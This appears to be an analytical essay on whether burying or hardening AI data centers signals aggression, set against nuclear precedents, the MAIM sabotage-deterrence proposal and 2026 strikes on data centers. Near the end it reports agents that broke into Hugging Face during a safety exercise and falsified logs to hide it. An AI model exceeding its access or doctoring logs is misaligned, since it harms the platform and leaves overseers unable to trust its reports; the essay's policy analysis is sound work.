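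The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that such attacks can force a program underground and create a false sense of security. In Iraq, "underground" mostly meant secret. The raid destroyed a reactor that foreigners knew about, and the program that replaced it was much harder to monitor.

Saddam had invaded Iran the year before the raid, so he was not a fearful ruler who only wanted to be left alone. Yet after the bombing his government tried harder to get a weapon, much as the spiral model predicts a frightened state would. An observer who sees a state respond this way to an attack should therefore be slow to conclude that its aims were defensive. Bombing a rival may also make the danger worse, even when a government has correctly judged that rival to be aggressive.

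### Why these cases give no base rate

Israel separated plutonium for nuclear weapons in a plant hidden beneath a building at Dimona, in the Negev desert. American inspectors visited the site in the 1960s but never found the plant. The public got a detailed description only in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician there, gave his account and photographs to the *Sunday Times*.

| Site | What outsiders saw | How they read it and what they did | What later evidence showed |
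|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bunkers and shelters | Over 700 hardened facilities and space for about 110,000 leaders | Team B saw plans to win a nuclear war, and other analysts disagreed; the United States debated its own civil defense | Leaders prepared for nuclear war but, according to former officials, feared an American attack and did not expect to win |
| Kumchang-ri | A large excavation | Washington suspected a nuclear plant and negotiated an inspection | Empty tunnels, while North Korea pursued weapons elsewhere |
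| Osirak | A reactor above ground | Israel saw a future source of bombs and destroyed it | The raid started a secret weapons program and forced it onto a slower route |
| Dimona | A reactor complex | American inspectors visited and found no weapons work | An underground plant separated plutonium for weapons |

This table is not a sound basis for estimating how often a buried site hides a weapons program. Three of the four rows involve burial, and each came to public attention because somebody suspected the worst or revealed a secret. The table omits ordinary tunnels that worried nobody and weapons plants that nobody has discovered.

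Famous cases can be misleading if tunnels that hide weapons programs are more likely to become famous. As a made-up example, suppose states have dug 1,000 large military tunnels, and 50 of them hide weapons programs. If 25 of those 50 become famous, along with 25 of the other 950, then half of the famous tunnels hide weapons programs, compared with 5% of all tunnels.

How the evidence came out also affected which cases are in the table. Historians could question Soviet officers because the Soviet Union collapsed, and they know about Iraq's program largely because Iraq lost a war. There are fewer cases to study from governments that stay in power, win their wars and keep their secrets.

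Counting cases is difficult too. The Soviet Union could be one case or more than 700, depending on whether we count governments or bunkers. There is also little evidence about bombing, since, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare. To calculate a base rate, a researcher would have to list every large tunnel that states dug in some period, find out what was in each, and judge what its builders wanted, but governments keep most of the necessary records secret.

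## Why would a state harden an AI site?

In 2026 Iran and Ukraine attacked data centers, and officials in the United Arab Emirates and Russia began to consider putting some of their countries' data centers underground. Most of the damaged buildings served ordinary customers. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had already argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments will be ready to attack the data centers behind the most advanced AI, and that states should agree not to fortify them.

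### What an AI site consists of

An AI site here means a data center that trains or runs frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. It includes the chips, the power supply, the cooling system and the model's stored *weights*, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

A model's weights are the easiest part to protect from bombs, because a state can keep copies of the file in several vaults. A modest bunker could hold enough chips to run some copies of a finished model. Training a new frontier model underground would be much harder, since it takes an enormous number of chips working together.

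The UAE's AI campus in Abu Dhabi shows how large an AI site can be. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the original design covered 10 square miles and had a capacity of 5 gigawatts. The first phase alone, Stargate UAE, will have a capacity of 1 gigawatt and cost $30 billion.

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so a buried gigawatt site would need cooling equipment on the surface. It would also need power lines or a power plant there, and an attacker could hit any of these without reaching the chips. The Americans similarly aimed at the ventilation shafts at Fordow. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily.

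A site this big is also hard to hide. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show the Stargate UAE construction site. The location was not public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that it was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

Outsiders have much more trouble seeing what the chips are doing. Even above ground, a building that trains a new model may look just like one that answers customers' questions, so burial would probably add little secrecy about how the chips are used.

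### What burial would cost

Cost estimates differ widely, partly because they are for sites of very different sizes. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) cites figures from Larry Hall, who sells bunker real estate in Kansas. He said a nuclear-hardened underground data center in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as a new one on the surface. At that price, a shelter the size of a Manhattan city block might cost $200 million, not including energy, cooling or servers. Most of Hall's clients want something smaller.

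The Russian consultancy iKS-Consulting, cited in tv3.lt's *„Turime lįsti po žeme*, puts the premium lower. It estimates that a conventional data center costs about 11 million euros per megawatt of computing load and an underground one 30 to 40 percent more. The extra money pays for things like waterproofing, shaft ventilation and hoists to lower the equipment.

If that premium held for a gigawatt site, burial would add roughly 3 to 5 billion euros, which is not prohibitive compared with the $30 billion price of Stargate UAE. But nobody has shown that the premium would hold at that scale. One expert quoted by tv3.lt expects Russia to build underground sites of only 5 to 10 megawatts, and the head of an engineering company doubts that they will become popular, because they are so difficult to build.

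Hendrycks and colleagues are far more pessimistic. They say burial can make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They are thinking of the world's largest supercomputer, which would pose cooling problems that no small bunker has. They don't break the figure down, so it is unclear how much is for digging and how much is for chips the project would have to buy anyway.

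Delay may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Hall estimates that an underground data center takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface. Multiplying his surface construction times by three to five, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, gives four and a half to fifteen years.

Chips age quickly. The Russian company Yandex says its supercomputers use a chip that Nvidia released in 2020. By October 2026 the most powerful of them ranked 101st on a list of the world's fastest, according to Newsbeast's *Ουκρανικά drones χτύπησαν το μεγαλύτερο data center της Ρωσίας* (2026). The builders of an underground site would have to guess years in advance how much space, power and cooling later chips will need, and enlarging a cavern is much harder than adding another building.

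### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, is a form of deterrence in which each state holds back from seizing AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage any project that attempts it. The term comes from a March 2025 paper by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

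Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and even neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. If the state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

"Superintelligence Strategy" presents an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors, as the most worrying stage of AI development. It describes a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. Rivals would therefore have less and less time to stop the project.

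Hendrycks and colleagues write that states compete because they have to protect themselves, not because they want to dominate, which makes the race a security dilemma.

The paper describes a series of possible escalating responses. A state would start with espionage and might move on to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers or their power plants, and finally broader hostilities. The paper says physical attacks are probably unnecessary and recommends that states improve their cyber capabilities to avoid resorting to them.

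MAIM threatens to disable a project before its owner can finish it. Its name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it does not rely on retaliation. In September 2025, between the two wars with Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear program.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the standoff already exists, but that states need to work to keep it stable. They want each government to make clear what it would do at each stage of escalation, so that nobody mistakes the sabotage of one project for the start of a general war. They also want states to keep AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, who might not respond rationally to threats.

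They also recommend building large data centers far from cities. Ukraine's October 2026 strike on a Yandex data center in the city of Vladimir shows why. Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* reports that the strike damaged electrical substations and that parts of the city lost power.

Another measure is transparency. Inspections could show that a data center only runs consumer services, which would give rivals less reason to attack it. A human inspector might pick up trade secrets or classified information, so one proposal, offered as speculative, is to have an AI system examine the code on site and report only whether the project is keeping to its declared limits.

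### What the proposal says about hardening

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying AI facilities would fail and that states should not try it. They point out that burial is expensive and slow, and that it does not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction, or deter the project by threatening something else that its owner values.

Even if burial is impractical, the paper calls for "formal understandings" against such fortification, because rumors of a fortified site could alarm a rival whether or not anyone finished one. It cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. Team B objected to Soviet shelters on similar grounds.

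Hendrycks and Khoja are a little more precise, advising against hardening that rivals could see as a "drastic escalation", but they do not say where that begins. A stronger fence is surely acceptable and building inside a mountain probably is not, but many kinds of hardening fall between the two.

They also discuss a state that hardens its project after it has rejected demands for transparency and negotiation and its rivals have escalated. They write that those rivals would then have "ample confirmation" of its "belligerent intentions". This is a conditional version of the deterrence reading, since the inference depends on the refusals as well as the hardening.

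The same essay counts the cost of hardening as a benefit of MAIM, because money a rival spends on protection cannot go to research. Threats could therefore slow a project by making its owner build underground, even though the essay treats building underground, in some circumstances, as a reason for harsher action.

### Other reasons to protect a data center

Most data centers already have some protection, for reasons unrelated to winning a race for superintelligence. John Bekisz, a security consultant, told Jones that companies have long worried about car bombs and smuggled explosives. They use vehicle barriers, blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry, but protecting against missiles "has not been the top priority".

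A state may also worry that another state or a criminal group will steal a model's weights and run the model without paying to train it. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to guard the weights so that terrorists cannot use a powerful model to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Burying the chips would do little to prevent theft, since a thief is more likely to hack the network or bribe an employee than to break into the building.

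Security against theft can also keep out foreign intelligence services, and the lower rungs of MAIM's ladder depend on those services getting in. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI labs "remarkably lax" and list this among the reasons states can sabotage frontier projects today. A lab that tightened its security would be following the 2025 paper's advice on terrorism but weakening the deterrence the paper relies on.

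Some owners build underground for more ordinary reasons. Rock keeps out storms, and its steady temperature can reduce cooling bills. The governor of Kemerovo, a Russian coal region, said that putting data centers in exhausted open-pit mines would save on construction and cooling, according to tv3.lt. The cooling savings would matter much less at a gigawatt site, because it would soon warm the rock around it.

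### Attacks on data centers in 2026

The first attacks came in the Gulf in March, soon after the war with Iran began. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division, said drones had "directly struck" two of its data centers in the UAE, and a drone that landed near one in Bahrain had damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes Amazon's statement that the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power. Fire suppression then caused water damage.

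The disruption seemed limited at first because Amazon spreads its services over several buildings in each region, but the damage took a long time to repair. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in mid-September that Amazon's data centers in both countries were still offline.

In July Iran said it had struck Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The claim came through Iranian state-linked media, so it is much weaker evidence than Amazon's account of the damage in March.

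Amazon's sites were general cloud facilities, but the attacks in Russia came closer to AI development. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reports that on 8 October, Ukrainian drones shut down a Yandex data center in Sasovo that housed two of the three supercomputers the company uses to develop its AI model. Ukrainian drones hit two more Yandex sites over the next three days.

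On 14 October, Ukrainian drones attacked an unfinished data center in Balakovo that belongs to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Its plans include a new supercomputer worth 500 billion rubles, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia*. Russia had been striking Ukrainian data centers for the previous month, and President Volodymyr Zelensky called one of the Yandex strikes a "tit-for-tat response".

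The strikes are poor evidence about MAIM, even though Reuters judged, according to Newsbeast, that they seemed to target Moscow's effort to build AI that could compete with American and Chinese systems. Russia and Ukraine were already at war and had been attacking each other's refineries, ports and warehouses. Russia was also not close to AI dominance. Sberbank estimates that it and Yandex are up to nine months behind the world's leaders, and the gap may be larger, since Sberbank's chief executive admits that both companies struggle to buy modern chips.

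The attacks show that a physical strike can cause long delays. Rebuilding the Yandex data centers could take up to six months, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026). But Yandex says its three supercomputers survived undamaged and that it has moved them to new sites, as UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground due to attacks* reports. If that is true, Yandex moved its most valuable machines out of known target sites within weeks, far sooner than anyone could have dug a tunnel for them.

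### What companies and governments have built

Public reports up to November 2026 describe no buried site in any country that trains frontier models. They describe ordinary data centers in old mines and bunkers, and a growing number of plans.

| Place | Underground data centers already built | Plans and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Commercial sites in reused underground spaces | A private missile-base conversion, and buried computing modules for the military |
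| China | Sites in reused underground spaces | None reported |
| UAE | None reported | Dispersal, air defenses, and some sites underground or inside mountains |
| Russia | None reported | Official advice to bury strategic sites, and early talks between companies |

Armies have kept computers in mountains for a long time. The American command center at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado has operated since 1967, according to the newsletter Data Center Richness. An Australian investor is now building an AI data center about 50 meters underground in a former Titan I nuclear missile base. 24tv.ua, citing Business Insider, reports that he is spending about $30 million on the renovation, a thousandth of the price of Stargate UAE.

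Two American companies, Traysar and Armada, said in the autumn of 2026 that they would explore burying AI computing modules for the military. According to ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных*, Armada's largest module has a capacity of 10 megawatts, which could run a model near the troops who use it but not train a frontier model. Microsoft also hinted in April that it was building protected data centers, without making clear what it is building or what the site will run.

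Much less is public about China. Reuters mentions only that companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centers in disused mines, Cold War bunkers or caves. This does not connect any Chinese site with frontier AI, but a government that wanted to keep such a site secret would not announce it, so one could still exist.

The most ambitious plans are in the UAE. Six people, all speaking anonymously, told Reuters that officials were revising plans for the 5-gigawatt campus because of the war, and four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were also considering interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan. G42, the Emirati firm leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

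The Record notes 2023 reports that some Russian companies were considering moving data from the Moscow area to the far side of the Ural Mountains, partly because of drones. Official advice to go underground came later, about two weeks after the first strike on Yandex. Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* reports that the digital ministry proposed burying data centers, camouflaging them and giving them drone defenses.

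Lighter protection is much cheaper. TechRadar's *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing* (2026) quotes an investment director who estimates that nets, sensors and backup connections add 5 to 10 percent to a site's cost. So far, the state-owned telecommunications company Rostelecom has only held talks with a mining company about underground sites, according to Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026).

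Neither government seems to be thinking mainly about training frontier models. The Emirati officials have considered putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The Russian ministry's top category covers sites whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more. A training run does not need that kind of protection, because its developers can save their progress and resume elsewhere if they have enough chips. Even if Russia built ten underground data centers of 10 megawatts each by 2031, the most tv3.lt's expert predicts, their combined capacity would be a tenth of Stargate UAE's.

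## Which reading fits the hardening of AI sites?

Public reports do not yet describe a buried data center that trains frontier models, so nobody can test the two readings on a real case. But researchers already disagree about what such a site would mean, mostly as critics and defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states should deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

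### Why a rival would want to object early

Suppose the United States and China each feel safe only because each could stop the other's most dangerous AI project. If China then builds a data center that the United States cannot disable, the United States loses that protection, whatever China's reasons for building it. China could finish a superintelligent system there even if the United States knew about the project, which would be the equivalent of a nuclear breakout.

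Promises would not replace the lost protection. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Even the owner's allies would have reason to object, since the owner might lose control of the system.

An underground site also takes years to build, and for most of that time it contains no chips. During that period, a rival that objects can use protests, sanctions or a block on chip sales. Once the chips are running underground, the rival has to choose between a much larger attack and accepting the result. This is Ehud Barak's closing-window argument again, and as in his case, it establishes urgency but not what the owner wants.

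Hendrycks and Khoja's version does bear on motive, because they treat hardening as proof of belligerence only after the owner has refused transparency and negotiation. An owner that only wanted to be safe could have shown its rival that the project was harmless. If it had a workable way to do that and hardened its facilities instead, that choice is better evidence of belligerence than the hardening itself.

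One problem with this argument is that defending a project against sabotage would, according to Hendrycks and Khoja themselves, "trade off heavily with competitiveness". A government that wanted to win a quick race would probably rather spend the next three years adding chips on the surface than burying the site. Burial suits a government that expects either a long competition or an attack, so an aggressive state may be less likely to bury an AI site than a missile base.

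The premise that a sole owner of superintelligence could dominate everyone else is also disputed. In a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will produce neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defense against its missiles. The defender can use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its systems from networks, and the attacker cannot rehearse the strike. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a large gap between rivals may never open. They put China about six months behind the United States and think it could probably steal an American model if it wanted to.

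Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors, could turn a small lead into a huge one. Most frontier AI companies are planning for this, and the essay argues that states cannot stake their security on the companies being wrong. This is a good reason to watch a rival closely but a weaker reason to attack a nuclear power, because a government must weigh an uncertain chance of domination against a fairly clear risk of war.

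Fearon's argument will calm governments only if they believe it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that leaders may strike because they fear a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if that advantage is technically unrealistic.

### Why sabotage threats would cause hardening

If a government announces that it will sabotage threatening AI projects, every owner of a large data center has a reason to harden it. That includes owners who use their chips only to answer customers' questions, since they cannot be sure that a foreign intelligence service will recognize this. A fearful owner is almost as likely to harden a site as an aggressive one, so hardening reveals very little about the owner's aims. If the government responds by threatening the site, it confirms the fear that led to the hardening.

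MAIM is a proposal by private authors, and Wildeford and Delaney note that nations do not yet operate under it. But owners may harden their sites before any government announces such a policy. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, mentions calls in war colleges, military journals and Silicon Valley for bombing data centers, and warns that the idea is "taking hold in capitals around the world", though this is one speaker's impression. The attacks on data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine in 2026 gave owners stronger reason to worry, although they were part of ordinary wars.

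The spiral reading also makes it harder to infer belligerence from hardening that follows sabotage. Each act of sabotage makes a fearful owner more likely to harden its sites, so by the time the rival has climbed several rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, fearful and aggressive owners would both be hardening theirs. A refusal of inspections is also weaker evidence than it seems, because fear of sabotage could explain it too.

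Hendrycks and Khoja dispute the charge that sabotage threats are the provocation. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercive act is seeking total dominance, and that threatening to stop it is self-defense. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. They think frightened states would attack each other's projects anyway, and with less warning if nobody had discussed the rules.

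If a government is seeking dominance, its fear of sabotage comes from its own conduct. But its rival is still trying to find out whether it is seeking dominance, and a developer that wants to dominate would build much the same data center as one that is afraid of falling behind. Wildeford and Delaney also observe that most people now regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous. An owner who shares this view will see sabotage as unprovoked, whatever its rival intended.

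Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as officials come to understand the danger, and point out how absurd mutual assured destruction would have sounded in 1930. They may be right, but a government that makes threats before the norms change will look like an aggressor to the state it is trying to restrain.

A spiral could begin even if neither side buries its facilities. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes two governments that each expect an attack if the other thinks they are close to superintelligence. Each then has a reason to attack first. Hardening might help, since a government whose project would survive a surprise attack has less need to attack first.

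### Is a hardened data center like a missile silo?

Some RAND researchers recommend hardening for this reason. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He also wants the United States to conceal, disperse, defend and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect an attack on it to succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, and they draw on what stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

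Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward. The superpowers avoided nuclear war because each had weapons that would survive a first strike, which made striking first pointless. MAIM would keep AI projects vulnerable, so that striking first would remain worthwhile.

Whether the comparison works depends on what the hardening protects. A missile in a silo deters an attack by surviving, and its owner does not have to improve it. An AI project that survives keeps producing new capabilities, so its rival's position may get worse every month. Mazarr thinks this will matter little, because superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and no single moment will let one country impose its will. If he is right, protecting a data center is a lot like protecting a missile, but it is more like protecting a bomb factory if a recursion can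 turn a short lead into a decisive one.

David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, suggested that getting from a recursion to superintelligence would take days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. On either estimate, a state that wanted to run its recursion underground would probably have to start digging well before the recursion began. Its rival would have to judge the site years before anything dangerous happened there, when the builders might not know what they would eventually run there.

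Mazarr also doubts that MAIM's threats are credible. He writes that without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. If so, a country that buries a site takes little away from its rival, which could not have stopped its progress anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja think stopping a rival's progress would take much less, since frontier projects depend on a few huge sites, fragile chip supplies and companies with poor security.

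A problem with Mazarr's plan is that it treats hiding a site and hardening it as parts of the same program. A rival can still count and photograph a hardened site in plain view, but it has to guess about a hidden one. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the main danger comes from a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own. If China followed the same advice, each country would know less about the other.

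Not everyone who favors hardening would want it only for safety. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States hardens its AI projects, obscures their progress and promises massive retaliation for sabotage. They call this risky, but say it keeps open "the option of decisive US victory". A Chinese official who read that could reasonably conclude that American hardening might come from both fear and ambition.

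### How AI sites differ from enrichment plants

In Iran's case, the most informative clue was uranium enriched to 60 percent, which civilian reactors do not need. AI chips offer no such clue because a bank, a drug company or an army can use the same ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same RAND collection, say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so similar and closely connected that checking compliance with a limit would mean looking into a country's military and economic secrets.

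MAIM's nearest equivalent to 60 percent enrichment is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this a usable red line, and say sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation on their own. But an inspector can sample uranium, whereas detecting a recursion requires examining the software and what the copies of the model are doing.

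Private companies own most of the sites, so it is harder to infer a government's intentions from the hardening. A company might harden a building to satisfy its insurer or win a military contract. Arnold notes that leading Chinese AI companies have close ties to the government and must assist it on request, so an American analyst might treat a Chinese company's bunker as state policy. An analyst who does so should also consider how easily the US government could take over an American company's bunker in an emergency.

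AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. When Iran refuses inspectors, it breaks commitments that other states can cite. A company that turns away foreign inspectors today breaks no such commitment and is probably just protecting its trade secrets, so its refusal is very weak evidence.

Software progress is also difficult to see from outside. Arnold says observers can track chips, data centers and computing power, but progress also depends on better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model built with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Observers can also overestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a rush toward superintelligence.

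False alarms would be a problem even for a very good intelligence service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has 100 large data centers, one of which is running a recursion, and that analysts classify each site correctly 95 percent of the time. They would probably flag the right site, but also about five of the 99 harmless ones. Any site on their list would have only about a one-in-six chance of being the right one.

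Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it is a feature of the race itself and that MAIM includes measures to improve visibility. This reply is fair but incomplete, because a government that has threatened to act on what it sees has more to lose from being wrong than one that only watches. Arnold adds that some of the inspection tools MAIM relies on do not exist yet and might arrive too late.

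A related criticism is that an owner cannot know where a rival's limit lies. Wildeford and Delaney compare AI progress to slicing a salami, because no single step is obviously the one that justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague limits can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test that limit. The cyberattack comparison is less helpful for hardening, because a company that reinforces its roof may not know that it has alarmed anyone, whereas someone who shuts down a power grid knows it is an attack.

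The United States and China could also harden their sites in the same years, each seeing its own work as a precaution and the other's as preparation for a bid for dominance. Each government could then ask its own companies why they are protecting their sites. If most are worried about drones and thieves, officials would have a rough idea of how often frightened owners harden their sites, which is the number that outsiders most lacked in Iran's case. They should remember that their own companies' explanations will probably sound more innocent to them than a rival's would.

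### Which of the six tests can anyone run today?

| Test | What it would involve for an AI site | Can outsiders run it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing against threats | Comparing the decision to harden with attacks and threats | Partly; Russian and Emirati plans followed attacks, but decision dates are often secret |
| Ordinary assets | Checking whether the owner also protects government records, banks and other services | Partly, where governments publish their plans |
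| Declared or hidden | Checking whether the owner announced the site and its purpose | Partly; a gigawatt site is hard to hide, but its purpose is not |
| Access for inspectors | Seeing whether the owner accepts a fair inspection | No; governments have not agreed on inspectors or procedures |
| What happens when pressure eases | Watching construction after a rival relaxes its threats or export controls | No; the United States tightened its chip controls in November 2026 |
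| What is inside | Learning what the chips are computing | No, except through spies or the owner's cooperation |

Russia's and the UAE's plans followed drone strikes and cover more than AI. In both cases, the tests that outsiders can partly run favor the spiral reading. But neither country is close to leading the race, so we can learn little from them about what a hardened American or Chinese site would mean.

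Outsiders cannot yet run the tests that would best distinguish a bid for dominance from a precaution. A government could make the inspection test possible by agreeing to inspections at home, but it can do little alone to make the others possible.

### How could a state protect a site without alarming its rival?

An owner could publish the site's location, purpose and planned level of protection before construction begins. A rival would then learn about the site from the owner rather than from a satellite photograph, which is how the world learned about Behjatabad. But an aggressive owner could easily make such an announcement too, and it could be false. Arnold expects rivals to spread disinformation that understates their progress. Announcing a site is useful mainly because it gives inspectors claims to check.

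Protection for AI sites should be scaled to thieves and drones. Fences, guards, nets and blast-resistant walls can stop a burglar, a truck bomb or a small drone. They would not stop a great power with heavy missiles, so that power's government would lose little if a rival built them.

This is harder to do with digital security. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends a security standard that rises in phases from current best practice to protection against sophisticated nation-state attackers. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, companies could use the standard to show customers and insurers how secure they are. An owner would have good reason to want the highest level, since a spy who stole a model's weights could pass them to anyone. But the same security would keep out a rival that wanted to monitor the project or quietly disable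 it.

As a compromise, an owner could guard the weights as well as possible but leave the power supply and cooling equipment on the surface. A rival could then stop the site in an emergency but could not easily steal the weights. Wildeford and Delaney mention making AI deliberately vulnerable to attack as one way to uphold MAIM. After the strikes of 2026, an owner may not accept that risk, particularly if the site also serves hospitals and banks. Air defenses that work against drones but not ballistic missiles would reduce the risk somewhat, though an owner who has bought them will be tempted to buy better ones.

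A country could let inspectors count the chips, examine the building and return without notice. Both countries would have to accept inspections, because a country that accepted them alone would feel like a defeated state. The inspectors would also need to avoid learning trade secrets, and Arnold warns that watching a rival's progress is not very different from stealing the research behind it. Inspectors who found no violations at one site would learn little about the others, just as those who found empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri learned little about the rest of North Korea's nuclear work. To be convincing, an inspection system would have to account for most of a country's advanced chips.

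Hendrycks and Khoja list location verification among measures states could adopt. One method is to send a signal to a chip from a server in a known place and time the reply. If the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. If nobody had tampered with the chips, this could show that a shipment never reached its intended country, but not whether the chips were under a mountain.

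Verifying what the chips are computing is harder. Training a large model usually involves thousands of chips exchanging data almost constantly for weeks, which might look different from answering customers' questions. But a recursion could consist largely of many copies of a finished model doing research, which might look much like a busy commercial service from the outside. Inspectors would probably have to examine the tasks themselves, which companies most want to keep private.

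To address part of this problem, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could form a "cartel" to make military AI systems recognizably different from civilian ones, rather than to limit AI. Members could use distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, for example. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and profitable markets. If the markers were reliable, an owner could bury a civilian data center with less risk of alarming anyone. The markers would help less against a recursion, which could take place on civilian hardware at a private company.

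Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will not accept any of this without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage provides one. They say early work on verification looks promising. Pressure may well lead a state to accept inspectors, but it can also lead the state to hide its chips. A state is probably more likely to accept inspections if they are offered before any sabotage and on terms that apply to both countries.

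Mazarr proposes that countries promise not to attack, but acknowledges that such a promise would be easy to make and break. It would be more credible if the countries also limited something they would need for an attack. Such limits are difficult for cyberattacks because governments keep their methods secret and also use many of them for ordinary spying.

### The US-China dialogue on AI

The United States and China now have an official dialogue in which they could discuss such measures. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the agreement after the two presidents met in Washington in late September. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* gives the Chinese government's account, which says the countries will discuss the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The US government calls the talks the Super Intelligence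 Dialogue, after Donald Trump's preferred name for AI.

Beijing has spoken well of the talks. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who wanted them to continue but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has described the agenda in the most detail. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In November he added that the governments expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

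The announced topics do not include attacks on data centers, limits on hardening or inspections of AI sites. The incident channel might still help Beijing tell an accident from an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. If American agents did the same to a Chinese data center, Beijing could easily take it for deliberate sabotage. Washington could quickly warn Beijing that the break-in was unintended, although Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it.

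The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that unauthorized access by an autonomous agent was a likely trigger for a warning. Each government would first have to require its companies to report such incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters a project either way. That may be true of deterrence, but the uncertainty makes the spiral worse, because an owner that cannot tell an accident from an attack, or one attacker from another, has reason to protect itself against everyone.

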